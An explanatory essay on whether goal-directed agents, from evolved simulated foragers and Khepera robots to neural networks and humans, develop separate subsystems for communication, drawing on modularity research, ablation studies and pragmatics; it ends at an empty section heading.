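# Do goal-directed agents develop separate communication subsystems?

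## The question and what would count as an answer

Goal-directed agents often have to coordinate with others, and to do that they need to send and interpret signals. The question is whether they develop a separate communication subsystem or signal using the same parts that choose their other actions. A communication subsystem is a part that mainly produces or interprets signals. Changing or damaging it should have little effect on the agent's other abilities, and damage elsewhere should leave signalling mostly intact. Roboticists, machine-learning researchers, neuroscientists and philosophers of mind have all worked on versions of this question, mostly under different names and with different ideas of what would settle it.

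*The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues, 2023) simulates two agents on a circular track with a nest and five feeding sites, only one of which held food on any trial. Only the sender could detect food, and only when it stood on the right site. The pair scored only for the time the receiver spent at the food, and the receiver could pick up the sender's signal only while both were in the nest. Each sender ran on a tiny neural network with three inputs, five hidden neurons and three outputs, two for movement and one for the strength of a signal. The connections started out random, and 25,000 generations of simulated evolution favoured the networks that scored well. Pairs that could communicate ended up more than twice as successful as pairs that could not.

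The sender has an output just for signals, but that doesn't establish that it has a separate part for communication. When Bernard and colleagues forced the evolved senders to signal at a fixed strength wherever the food was, the pairs did just as well. The receivers relied on when the signal first reached them in the nest, or on how long it lasted, and both depended on how the sender moved.

### Goals, signals and cues

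Goal-directed control here means the processes by which an agent chooses actions for their expected effect on its goals. The standard psychological test for it is outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make the reward worthless and see whether the behaviour changes. A habit continues even when the outcome has lost its value. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before the test, they had 45 minutes of free access to either that flavour or a different one. Mice with little training pressed less when they had just filled up on the flavour the lever had earned.

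*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for turning observations into behaviour) if its actions had different effects on the world. This definition also covers artificial systems, though the forager fits it slightly awkwardly because its connections are fixed for life and adaptation happens across generations. But one can apply the definition to the whole evolutionary process, and the forager is still worth studying because it is so much simpler than a mouse.

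A signal is behaviour that selection or learning has shaped because of its effect on a receiver. A cue also informs others, but neither selection nor learning shaped it for that purpose. Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the height of a predator as an example. Other animals have evolved to respond to it, but predators did not grow tall to inform them. The biologists' definition of a signal that Smit uses is stricter, because it also requires that the receiver's response evolved to be affected by the signal. This condition excludes a shove, which is coercion. Scott-Phillips, in *The evolution of communication*, expresses the same test as whether action and reaction are both "designed" for their joint effect, which is easy to apply to agents that learn.

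The forager's arrival time began as a cue, because a sender that found food close to the nest got back sooner. Once receivers responded to the timing, selection could act on it, and it became a signal. *Discovering Agents* makes a similar distinction between incidental influence and directed influence, where the system would behave differently if the influence worked differently.

A dedicated channel is an output and an input that the designer reserves for messages and that have no other effect on the world. The forager's signal strength is one, unlike its wheels. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn objected that models with such channels cannot explain how communication starts, because sending and receiving are each useless until the other exists. Quinn's simulated robots had only wheels and proximity sensors.

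Emergent communication is signalling that agents learn or evolve without anyone giving them the meanings of the signals. Usually only the meanings emerge, and the channel is provided. In the typical set-up, as Cope and McBurney (2024) describe it in *Learning Translations*, agents get a discrete alphabet and a free channel to one another, and they form conventions during training. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) explicitly excludes implicit communication, such as the information in where agents position themselves. Much of what the forager does would therefore fall outside that survey's definition of the field.

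Agents can have a channel without using it, so researchers also check for positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, and positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does.

### One function or two

Write $o$ for what an agent observes, $m_{in}$ for the messages it receives, $a$ for its action and $m_{out}$ for the message it sends. The whole agent is then one function:

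$$\pi(o, m_{in}) = (a, m_{out})$$

Cope and McBurney factor this into an action policy and a message policy, for agents without memory:

$$m_{out} = \pi^c(o), \qquad a = \pi^e(o, m_{in})$$

Each agent first computes a message from its observation alone. The agents then send their messages, and each picks an action based on its observation and any messages it received.

An agent can be written in the second form without having two separate parts inside. Any function that returns a pair can be written as two functions that each return one member of the pair. If the agent picks its outputs at random, the chain rule of probability allows a similar split: $P(a, m \mid o) = P(m \mid o)\,P(a \mid o, m)$, where $m$ is the outgoing message. Cope and McBurney's version restricts only which inputs each policy may use, so the factoring is available even for an agent in which every neuron serves both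 purposes.

The notation can mislead, as it does for Cope and McBurney's own agents. Each agent has a single encoder, which turns the observation into an internal representation, and two "heads" that read from it, one for messages and one for actions. The equations omit the encoder for brevity, so they seem to describe two separate policies when the agent is actually one network that splits near the end.

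The forager's network splits into signal and movement outputs even later. Evolution set 77 numbers in each sender, and only seven of them belong to the signal output alone (five connections, plus that output's bias and time constant). Another 14 belong to the two movement outputs, and the remaining 56 serve both signaling and movement. A more basic problem with factoring this agent is that it communicates through its arrival time, which is part of $a$. The real message is therefore classed as "action" in the factored policy, while an idle output is classed as "message".

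### Three claims that go by one name

"Communication is separate" can mean that the wiring is separate, that the jobs are separate, or that the agent's current goals do not determine its messages. One of these can be true while another is false.

Structural modularity means that units are densely connected within groups and sparsely connected between groups. Functional specialisation means that different units do different jobs, however they are connected. Control independence is the degree to which an agent's current goals and plans do not determine what it communicates.

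Three imaginary versions of the forager show the difference:

- Give it two copies of its controller with no connections between them, and average their outputs. The wiring is as modular as one could like, but each copy both steers and signals, and the message follows the forager's goals exactly as before.
- Go back to one group of neurons, with connections running between all of them. Suppose that two neurons turn out to matter only for the signal and three only for steering, because the effects of the cross-connections happen to cancel. Now the jobs are separate and the wiring is not. If the signalling neurons also take in what the forager is currently after, its messages still depend on its goals.
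- Let all five neurons do everything, but let the forager emit a fixed signal for each feeding site whenever it enters the nest, even after a change in the rules has made it costly to have a partner at the food. Neither wiring nor jobs are separate here, yet the message ignores the goal.

Real networks show some of the same gaps. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks out of two groups of 25 neurons and gave each group its own image of a digit. The task required each group to recognise its own digit and to learn one bit about the other. The usual measure of structural modularity, $Q$, compares the clustering of connections with what a random network would show. For these networks it comes to

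$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually exist. Even at $Q$ above 0.4, which means that fewer than one in nine of the possible cross-connections are present, the groups specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ neared its maximum of 0.5. This is a toy setting, as Béna and Goodman stress, but one such case is enough to block the inference from wiring to jobs.

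A network can also separate different jobs when nobody has built in a division. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on eleven cognitive tasks and compared two tasks that share no computation. In networks with a common type of neuron (softplus), 74% of the units specialised in one of the two tasks.

Control independence differs from the other two senses of separateness because it concerns what drives the messages, not how the agent is laid out. An office printer has its own circuits and its own job, so it is separate in the other two senses, but it has no control independence because it prints exactly what the computer sends. Some animal signals go through a process called "emancipation", which looks like a move towards control independence. According to *Proposing a neural framework for the evolution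 of elaborate courtship displays*, a behaviour that has become a signal can decouple from its original trigger and then couple to new ones, such as the presence of a mate. An emancipated signal may therefore still depend on the animal's present goals.

The devaluation test suggests measuring control independence by changing the agent's goal and checking whether its messages change. In earlier experiments with people, many participants kept pressing a key for food after eating their fill, apparently out of habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this finding using a monetary loss instead of fullness. Most of its 107 participants adjusted their behavior, and habit-like pressing was associated with devaluation that had not really worked. Similarly, if an agent's messages stay the same, that may only mean the experimenter failed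 to change its goal.

Much of the vocabulary here goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 described the mind's perceptual and language systems as modules. A Fodor module is fast, automatic and "encapsulated", meaning closed to most of what the rest of the mind knows. The standard illustration of encapsulation is a pair of lines that still look unequal after one has measured them and found them the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine marks of a module. A module needs most of them to an appreciable degree, and encapsulation is close to essential. Speed, simple outputs and innateness matter little for the present question. Selective breakdown matters a great deal, because it is part of the definition of a communication subsystem. Automatic operation matters because the encyclopedia traces it to a system's insensitivity to the organism's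 "utilities", which is very nearly control independence. Encapsulation does not guarantee control independence, because a speech system whose only input is the agent's plan is encapsulated, yet the plan still determines what it says. Later writers loosened the idea of a module. Barrett and Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition* (2006), base it on functional specialisation alone, so they and Fodor could disagree about whether the same agent has a module.

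### Damage as evidence

Ablation means removing or replacing the activity of chosen units to see which abilities suffer. If silencing one of the forager's neurons ruins its signal but not its travel, that suggests the two are separate, but signalling may simply be more fragile, so that any damage would affect it first. A second ablation that ruins travel but spares the signal would rule out this explanation. Such a pair of results is called a double dissociation.

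*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* repeats the textbook case from brain injuries, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speaking and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding speech. Both abilities are communicative, so the case bears on whether they can be impaired separately from each other. To count as a communication subsystem, a mechanism must be one that can be impaired separately from the control of action. The forager that signals by arrival time would be unlikely to pass this test, because whatever disturbs its travel will tend to disturb the message as well.

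A communication subsystem could be a pattern of activity spread over neurons that all do other work too, and a search neuron by neuron would miss it. Saha and colleagues also trained networks of tanh neurons, in which most units contributed to both tasks. Silencing individual units produced no double dissociation, with a score of 0.00 on their index. They then looked for weighted mixtures of activity across the whole network and deleted one mixture at a time, leaving the rest alone. The score rose to 0.47, not far below the 0.59 that the softplus networks reached when individual units were silenced.

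A double dissociation between signalling and acting can also appear in an agent without a separate communication subsystem, so it is strong evidence for one but not proof. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 result in which Plaut and Shallice got crossed deficits from graded damage to a network without separate modules, and *Systemic neuropsychology* makes the same point about distributed systems in general. A double dissociation also doesn't establish control independence, which has to be tested by changing the agent's goals.

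### Parts that designers install

Finding a separate communication subsystem does not show that it developed, since the designer may have built it in. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, complain that nearly all models of the origin of communication fix at least one of these in advance: the channel, the roles of sender and receiver, or the forms that signals and responses can take. Their own agents move about a grid with scattered food, and each has a light. The model does not link the light to food, or movement to the light, in advance. Four evolving numbers govern each agent: how readily it uses its light ($b$), how far the light depends on food ($c$), how readily it moves ($m$) and how far it heads for other agents' lights ($d$). Blythe and Scott-Phillips count communication as present when the products $bc$ and $md$ are both close to 1,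 meaning that agents light up at food and others head for their lights.

The same question applies inside the agent. Cope and McBurney built the message head into their agents, so finding it by ablation would not show that the agents developed it. The agents learned how to use the head, and they may also have learned some further division within the shared encoder.

An agent's design can also keep a separate communication subsystem from forming. Bernard and colleagues gave the forager five hidden neurons, all connected to one another and all feeding both the movement outputs and the signal. A network that small and interconnected has very little room for a separate signaller, so the lack of one is weak evidence about larger agents.

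## Reasons to expect separation and reasons to doubt it

An agent larger than the forager would have room for a communication subsystem, but room alone is not enough to make learning or evolution produce one. Most of the proposed reasons to expect one come from work on modularity in general. They describe a pressure that splits networks into modules, but showing that the split would fall between communicating and acting takes a further premise, which is usually the weak part of the argument.

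To send a message, an agent has to choose what to convey and then encode that content as a signal the receiver can read. An argument about whether communication would separate from the rest of the agent can hold for encoding but not for the choice of content.

### Interference

Many artificial agents learn by gradient descent, which adjusts every weight (connection strength) a little at a time in the direction that reduces error. If the same weights serve both acting and signalling, the two jobs may call for opposite adjustments. The argument runs:

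1. Acting and signalling share weights.
2. Updates that improve the messages often make the actions worse, or the other way round.
3. Learning favours arrangements in which this happens less.

So the two jobs should drift onto different weights.

Let $L_a$ be the agent's error in acting and $L_m$ its error in signalling. Their gradients, $g_a$ and $g_m$, point in the direction in which each error grows fastest. A training step of size $\eta$ against the sum of the two changes the signalling error by roughly

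$$\Delta L_m \approx -\eta\,(g_m \cdot g_m + g_a \cdot g_m)$$

The first term always lowers the error, but the second raises it when the gradients conflict, because $g_a \cdot g_m$ is then negative. Suppose two shared weights have gradients $g_a = (3, -1)$ and $g_m = (-2, 1)$. The gradients sum to $(1, 0)$, so the step lowers the acting error by $3\eta$ and raises the signalling error by $2\eta$. If each job had its own copy of the weights, a step with the same $\eta$ would lower the acting error by $10\eta$ and the signalling error by $5\eta$.

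Some evidence suggests that interference can drive modularity. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (2019) credits Espinosa-Soto and Wagner with simulations in which modularity evolved to stop different patterns of activity in a network from disturbing one another, though those patterns were not messages and actions.

Premise 3 looks doubtful for gradient descent. In the example, the total error still falls by $\eta$, so training continues, and nothing in the procedure directly rewards separating the two jobs. Premise 2 may also fail in large networks. Two random directions in a space of $n$ weights typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.001 for a million weights, which is close to no conflict. A real agent's gradients are not random, so this shows only that conflict isn't inevitable. The gradients for the two jobs may even agree, since an agent that must return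 to food and also tell a partner about it needs to represent the food's location for both tasks.

Separate weights might not make the learning separate either. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) counts a learning system as modular only if both its learnable parts and the gradients that train them are independent. With a joint score like the forager pair's, feedback about a message depends on how both agents moved, so a message part could have its own weights and still not be modular by this definition.

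### Codes that outlast tasks

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved simulated logic circuits with four inputs, $X$, $Y$, $Z$ and $W$, and alternated between two goals:

$$G_1 = (X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ AND } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

$$G_2 = (X \text{ XOR } Y) \text{ OR } (Z \text{ XOR } W)$$

XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Both goals need the same two comparisons and differ only in the final step. When the goal switched every 20 generations, the circuits evolved separate parts for the two comparisons and adapted quickly to each switch. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were not modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) describes a version simple enough to solve mathematically, in which changing goals of this kind again produced modules and sped up evolution.

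The condition for separation is that the subproblems stay the same while the way they combine changes. Communication seems to meet this condition, because a word for "food" stays useful when the route to the food, the obstacles and the partner change. An agent with a separate encoder could relearn how to move without relearning how to talk.

The forager did not meet the condition, since its task never changed. If Bernard and colleagues had rearranged obstacles on the track every 20 generations while the receivers kept their code, steering would have had to change but encoding would not. The choice of what to communicate would often have had to change too, since on a track with a blocked site, the blockage might be what was worth reporting. The argument therefore supports a separate encoder much better than a separate part that decides what to say.

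*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) points out that it is unclear how many natural environments change in this modular way, or whether they do so often enough to matter. Whether modularity evolves also depends on how networks mutate. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that mutations which add random numbers to a network's connection strengths mostly fail to produce it.

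### The price of connections

Clune and colleagues tested a different explanation, that networks become modular simply because selection limits their wiring. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones add delay, so selection should favour fewer and shorter connections. If sparse networks tend to be modular, this selection should produce modules as a by-product.

Clune and colleagues gave their networks a task that Kashtan and Alon had also used, with an eight-pixel "retina" as input. The left and right halves could each contain a pattern that counted as an object, and the task was to detect whether both did. Every network received all 256 possible inputs. One treatment selected for accuracy alone, and the other also selected for a low sum of squared connection lengths, though this second criterion affected selection only a quarter of the time. They ran each treatment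 50 times for 25,000 generations. They then took networks that had reached perfect accuracy and changed the task to detecting whether either half contained an object. They also made the reverse change.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural modularity, $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Accuracy of the median network | 98% | 100% |
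| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Penalizing connections raised modularity even on a task that required information from every pixel at once, though by less. Combining this penalty with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

A similar pressure affects reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), raising the penalty on connections split the networks of navigating agents into modules for the X and Y directions. As the penalty rose further, the agents began using only information about the goal, and eventually their performance collapsed.

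In both experiments the networks split in ways that matched divisions already in the task. The two halves of the retina have different pixels, and moving along one axis requires little information about the other. But messages and actions often depend on the same information. Two fully separate parts would each have to work out where the food is, which would take more connections. So a connection cost could just as well favour one shared computation with a short branch to each output. In the forager, a connection cost would probably remove most inputs to the signal output, because a constant signal worked as well as the evolved one.

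Specialisation also does not require a biological energy budget. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found largely distinct sets of neurons for different kinds of task in models whose training did not penalise the number of active neurons. This is compatible with Clune and colleagues' finding that a connection cost can produce modules, since other causes may produce them too.

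### Competition between groups of neurons

Training can also make groups of neurons compete for work. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained networks to classify photographs and divided a layer of 512 neurons into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest response stayed active, and only that group learned from the classification error. They added a term to the training objective:

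$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left(\overline{H(q(x))} - H(\bar{q})\right)$$

Here $q(x)$ assigns each of the four groups a probability, which is higher for groups that respond more strongly to image $x$. $H$ is entropy, which is low when one group dominates and high when all four are equal. The first part of the new term rewards having one group dominate for each image, and the second rewards even use of the groups across images. Without the second part, a group with a small early lead could dominate for more images, learn from more of them and end up handling them all.

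The groups specialised. On a set of 100 image classes, the mutual information between an image's class and the winning group (a measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) was 0.649, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network. The maximum for four equally used groups is about 1.39. Accuracy was similar, at 57.8% compared with 58.8% in the ordinary network.

The damage tests provide weaker evidence. Silencing a group cut accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes it usually handled and by 11.4 points on the rest. But the gap between the two drops was nearly the same in an ordinary network whose neurons were divided into four arbitrary blocks, where accuracy fell by 32.2 and 21.6 points. Competition made a clearer difference one layer later, where the gap was about 18 points, compared with about 7 in the ordinary network.

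For this to work for communication, competition would have to divide jobs as well as situations. Each of Rossigneux and Haroun's groups handled certain kinds of image, but they all did the same job, classification. An agent that moves and signals at the same time has two jobs in one situation, and a rule that leaves only one group active would stop it from doing both. Competition therefore looks more promising for agents that alternate between talking and acting. The competition also came from an extra objective that the experimenters added, so we should not expect the same result from an agent trained only to do its task.

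### A code that others share

One reason is specific to communication, which depends on convention. Suppose a fraction $p$ of an agent's partners use one code and the rest use a second. If a message scores 1 when the partner understands it and 0 otherwise, the first code scores $p$ on average and the second scores $1-p$. When every partner uses the first code, an agent that switches alone scores 0, however convenient the second code would be for its own network.

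1. A signal works only if sender and receiver use the same code.
2. One agent can't change the code for everybody else.
3. The rest of the agent keeps changing as it learns.

An agent does better if its code is stored where other learning can't disturb it. A code can at least work without much help from the rest of the mind. Sperber and Wilson's *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading* describes the bee dance that indicates the direction and distance of nectar as purely coded, and such communication requires no ability to reason about what others think.

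However, a code can be stable without being separate. If an update elsewhere in the network damages the code, partners misunderstand, the signalling error rises and later updates repair the damage. An agent with shared weights could keep its code stable this way for as long as it keeps practising. Protecting the code from other updates matters more when an agent learns new tasks for a long time without talking to anyone. Premise 2 also fails for two agents that train only with each other, because they can change their code together.

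Convention also doesn't determine what a speaker chooses to say. An English speaker can't make "left" mean "right" by wanting to, but can decide whether to give directions and can give wrong ones. The argument therefore supports, at most, control independence for the encoding.

### Signals that others can believe

When agents' interests conflict, a receiver has reason to distrust any message the sender can choose freely. The economist Robert Frank argued in the 1980s that emotions help solve this problem, because people cannot easily fake or suppress the expressions that go with them.

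Imagine that half of all promises are honest, that 80% of people blush when they make a dishonest promise and that 10% blush when they make an honest one. Somebody who promises without blushing is then honest with probability

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

If liars learned to suppress their blushes, the probability would fall to $0.9/(0.9+1) \approx 0.47$, and a straight face would no longer be evidence of honesty. Honest people benefit from a signal that nobody controls. This is the only argument for separation that directly supports control independence.

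The biologist Robert Trivers proposed a related idea, that self-deception helps people deceive others because those who believe their own falsehoods give fewer signs of lying. Kurzban (2011), in *Two problems with "self-deception"*, doubts that there is a single self to deceive and proposes instead that the mind is made of modules, which can hold conflicting information. On this view, the part that talks is like a government's press secretary, who defends decisions made by others and may do it better without knowing the real reasons. Supporters often cite split-brain experiments, in which some patients fluently explain actions that the speaking half of the brain did not start.

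Frank's blush and Kurzban's press secretary are separate from the rest of the agent in different ways. The blush is credible because the person's goals don't control it. The press secretary always serves the person's interests but lacks information. Changing the agent's goals should therefore change what the press secretary defends but not the blush.

Kulkarni, in *The Computational Case for Hypocrisy*, also argues that it would be easier for evolution to add a part that explains behaviour than to remove the old drives that produce it. In this account, those drives are spread through the brain and serve many purposes, so evolution could not easily remove one without breaking others. Kulkarni compares the added part to LoRA, a method for adapting a trained AI model by adding a small number of new weights. The comparison is speculative and gives no evidence that brains evolved this way. LoRA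 is also a poor analogy for a separate speaker, because it usually changes computations inside many of the model's layers.

In a review for the London Review of Books, Fodor rejected the central inference of Kurzban's book *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite*. He did not accept that natural selection had shaped minds to fit their ancestral environment, or that minds shaped this way would consist entirely of modules. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue that the field should stop using the term "modularity" altogether.

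A sender that secretly regains control of a trusted signal can exploit everyone who trusts it, so selection pushes towards control as well as away from it. The argument also does not apply when the agents' interests coincide, as they do for the two foragers.

### Speech as planned action

One reason to doubt separation is that people choose what to say by reasoning about what their listener wants and how they will respond. In an example from Sperber and Wilson, a teacher asks whether a student has handed in an essay, and the student replies that they have had a lot to do recently. The reply conveys "no" and offers an excuse. To choose it, the student needs to know what the teacher wants, what the teacher will infer and how the teacher would react to a blunt "no". The philosopher Paul Grice treated conversation as rational behaviour of this kind, in which speakers choose utterances to affect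 hearers by getting them to recognise the speakers' intentions.

Philip Cohen and Raymond Perrault turned the idea into a method for planning programs in the late 1970s. They represented acts such as informing and requesting as steps in a plan, with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects on what the hearer believes or wants. A forager that planned this way might have two steps available when its partner is hungry and the food is at site 3:

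- Inform the partner that the food is at site 3. The sender must believe this, and the effect is that the partner believes it too.
- Lead the partner to site 3. The partner must be willing to follow, and the effect is that both agents arrive there.

The planner works back from the goal of having the partner at the food and picks whichever step takes less effort. One search covers both talking and walking, using the same knowledge and goals, so the planner doesn't need a separate part to decide when to talk.

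One argument against separation is that the right message can depend on anything the agent knows or wants, and a part without access to all of this would sometimes choose badly. This is a good reason to keep the choice of content under goal-directed control. It doesn't show that encoding must also be under that control, since a planner could select "inform, site 3" and pass it to a separate encoder.

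Handing it over has its own cost. Let $X$ be everything the agent knows, $Z$ what it passes to the encoder and $M$ the message. If the encoder has no other source of information, then

$$I(X; M) \le I(X; Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The message can never reveal more about what the agent knows than the handover did. With five equally likely feeding sites, identifying the right one takes $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, so a handover of two bits would leave some sites indistinguishable. A sender that may also need to report how much food there is, or how sure it is, needs more.

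This objection applies only to narrow interfaces, and even there the loss does no harm if the missing details would never have changed the message. A network can have a wide interface instead, but that makes a communication part harder to tell apart from the rest of the network, because more of what happens elsewhere affects it.

### A module for understanding speakers

A separate subsystem may be more likely to develop for receiving messages than for choosing them. In 2002 Sperber and Wilson argued that people have a mechanism dedicated to working out what speakers mean, which evolved as a specialised part of a broader ability to work out what others believe and intend. They had previously thought that people used general reasoning to interpret speakers. They call the mechanism a "module", by which they mean an autonomous mechanism for a particular domain or task, a looser definition than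 Fodor's.

They start from the claim that a speaker's words alone are compatible with many meanings. The usual way to find the intention behind an action is to ask which of its effects the person could have predicted and wanted. If somebody opens a fridge, a few such effects come to mind and one normally fits. But a speaker wants the hearer to recognise what they mean, so the hearer can't identify that effect first and work back to the meaning. There are also far more things to say than to do, and people routinely understand messages they had no reason to expect. Communication also involves intentions about other people's recognition of intentions, yet two-year-olds handle it well even though they fail standard tests of whether they understand that someone else has a false belief.

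Sperber and Wilson conclude that hearers interpret speech with a shortcut that would not work for other actions. Hearers consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that is relevant enough to have been worth saying. The shortcut is reasonable because a speaker who wants to be understood will try to make the intended meaning the easiest to reach.

In their example, Mary says that John is a soldier. If Peter has just asked whether they can trust John to defend their department's interests, the first satisfying interpretation is that John is loyal to a team. If Peter has asked what John does for a living, the first satisfying interpretation is that John serves in the army. Peter follows the same procedure to reach the metaphorical interpretation in the first case and the literal one in the second.

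The rival view is that general mind-reading is enough to interpret utterances. Cummings (2015), in *Theory of mind in utterance interpretation*, argues that interpretation is rational and holistic, meaning it can draw on anything the hearer knows, and that any account of the mechanism must reflect this. Sperber and Wilson's shortcut is open to this objection, because what comes to mind first depends on the hearer's whole memory and on the situation. *Reviving pragmatic theory of theory of mind* goes further, arguing that mind-reading and the use of language in context are too closely fused to separate.

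If either communication or mind-reading were just an application of the other, the two should fail together. *Why Pragmatics and Theory of Mind Do Not (Completely) Overlap* (Bosco, Tirassa and Gabbatore, 2018) reviews evidence that they don't always. Two studies of schizophrenia found that a significant share of patients who had trouble understanding speakers showed no trouble with mind-reading. Other studies found poor mind-reading without communication problems in people with bulimia or alcoholism. These findings look like a double dissociation, but they come from different conditions and different tests.

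Some of the tests are also poor at telling mind-reading apart from communication. A common measure of mind-reading includes questions about irony and figures of speech, so it partly measures communication. With independent measures, one study of schizophrenia found that mind-reading predicted how well patients understood irony but not metaphor, and a similar study found the opposite. Bosco and colleagues conclude that the two abilities overlap and that neither is part of the other, which goes against both Sperber and Wilson's version and the rival view.

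Communication may not depend on a single module. *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* reports a study from Ev Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT in which 776 people did eight hours of tasks that required them to go beyond the literal meaning. Performance varied along three dimensions: knowledge of social conventions, use of intonation, and causal reasoning from knowledge of the world. The last sounds like general intelligence. But people's scores can vary together for many reasons, including education, so these components need not be separate mechanisms.

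All this evidence compares understanding speakers with understanding minds, and none of it tests whether understanding speakers is separate from controlling action. Even if Sperber and Wilson are right, the module they propose could depend heavily on the agent's plans. Mazzarella's *Pragmatics, modularity and epistemic vigilance* describes the kind of mind they envisage as made of many specialised mechanisms that are highly interconnected.

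### What each argument predicts

Nearly every argument on both sides is compatible with an agent in which a general planner directs a separate encoder. To distinguish between the arguments, researchers have to vary the pressure each one relies on, or find damage that affects what an agent chooses to say but not how well it plans.

| Argument | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
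| Interference | More separation where updates for messages and actions conflict, especially in small networks | Heavy conflict that persists without any separation |
| Recombined goals | A separate encoder in agents that keep one code across changing tasks | Equal separation after training on one fixed task |
| Connection cost | More separation as connections become expensive, if messages and actions need different information | A higher cost that only merges the two jobs |
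| Competition | Separate groups in agents that talk and act at different times | Groups that each handle some situations and do both jobs in them |
| Convention | Protected codes in agents with many partners or long gaps between conversations | Codes that survive new learning equally well in fully shared networks |
| Credibility | Signals outside the agent's control, or speakers without full information, where partners have reason to distrust each other | Trusted signals that change as soon as lying becomes profitable |
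| Speech as planned action | Messages that change with the agent's goals and with what its partner knows | Damage that ruins the choice of messages and leaves other planning intact |
| Loss at an interface | Worse messages when a narrow link connects planning to encoding | A narrow link that costs nothing even when the details matter |
| Comprehension module | Failures to understand speakers in agents that can still predict what others will do | Two abilities that always fail together |

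## Evolved robots and simulated animals that signal

Some simulated robots have networks small enough that one can trace a signal from sensor to wheels. A separate communication subsystem would be easy to spot there. As with the forager, though, not finding one would be only weak evidence about larger agents.

### Two robots that must leave together

Quinn used simulated versions of the Khepera, a small cylindrical robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors. Two of them start close together and have ten seconds to move 25 cm without colliding or losing contact. They can easily cover that distance at their top speed of 8 cm per second, but agreeing on a direction is hard. The sensors reach just under 5 cm, so a robot that sets off alone will probably lose its partner. A cylinder also looks the same from every side, so neither robot can detect which way the other is facing.

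Each robot went through 90 trials with 90 different partners. Both members of a pair got the same score, and each collision reduced that score by about a tenth. Evolution ran for 2,000 generations in populations of 180. Of 30 runs, 27 produced robots that consistently scored above 0.975 out of 1.

In all the successful runs, one robot led and the other followed, although nothing about either robot determined its role beforehand. In one run that Quinn analysed in detail, both robots turn anticlockwise until they almost face each other. The first to finish turning moves close to its partner and shuffles back and forth. When the partner finishes turning, it backs away and the first robot follows. The partner then leads in reverse as the pair travels.

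The shuffling signals the partner to lead. A robot that senses its partner close beside it while it is still turning will back away. If it finishes turning without sensing its partner there, it starts to shuffle and becomes the follower. In a minority of starting positions, the two finish turning at nearly the same time and settle their roles in a more complicated way.

### Following the signal through the network

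Two sensors and four neurons remained after Quinn removed everything that had no effect. Sensor 0 sits in front of the left wheel and sensor 3 is near the front. When neither detects anything, neuron 3 fires constantly and turns the robot anticlockwise, so sensor 0 is usually the first to detect the partner. What happens next depends on how close the partner is:

1. A very close partner saturates sensor 0. If this lasts for three time steps, neuron 0 fires.
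2. Neuron 0 activates neuron 2, and together with neuron 3 they put the wheels into reverse. The robot has received the signal and becomes the leader.
3. With a more distant partner, neuron 0 stays silent and the robot keeps turning until sensor 3 detects the partner.
4. Sensor 3 activates neuron 1, which drives the robot forward. Moving forward weakens sensor 3's input, so the robot turns back towards its partner and then advances again.
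5. When the robot gets very close, sensor 0 makes it back off briefly. The resulting back-and-forth movement is the signal.

Neuron 0 works as a short timer. A neuron's internal charge $m$ at time $t$ is

$$m_t = (1-\gamma)\,m_{t-1} + \sum_n w_n i_n$$

where $i_n$ are its inputs, $w_n$ their weights and $\gamma$ the fraction of charge that leaks away at each step. For neuron 0, $\gamma$ is zero, so its input accumulates until it fires. This is how the robot distinguishes a partner that stays close from one that is only briefly in range.

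Every part of this network that handles the signal also helps to steer:

| Part | Role in movement | Role in communication |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 0 | Keeps the robot from driving into its partner | Picks up the signal |
| Sensor 3 and neuron 1 | Drive the robot forward when its partner is ahead | Bring the robot close enough to signal |
| Neurons 0 and 2 | Help put the wheels into reverse | Produce the leader's response |
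| Neuron 3 | Turns the robot when it detects nothing | Contributes to the leader's response |

Neuron 0 comes closest to being a dedicated receiver, because it fires only after the kind of sustained closeness that the signal creates. But it can only help move the wheels, and it probably also helps the robot avoid collisions. Removing neuron 1 should cause the robot to lose both its signal and its ability to follow. Quinn did not test this by ablation, but judging by the wiring, this robot almost certainly has no separate communication subsystem.

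### From collision avoidance to signalling

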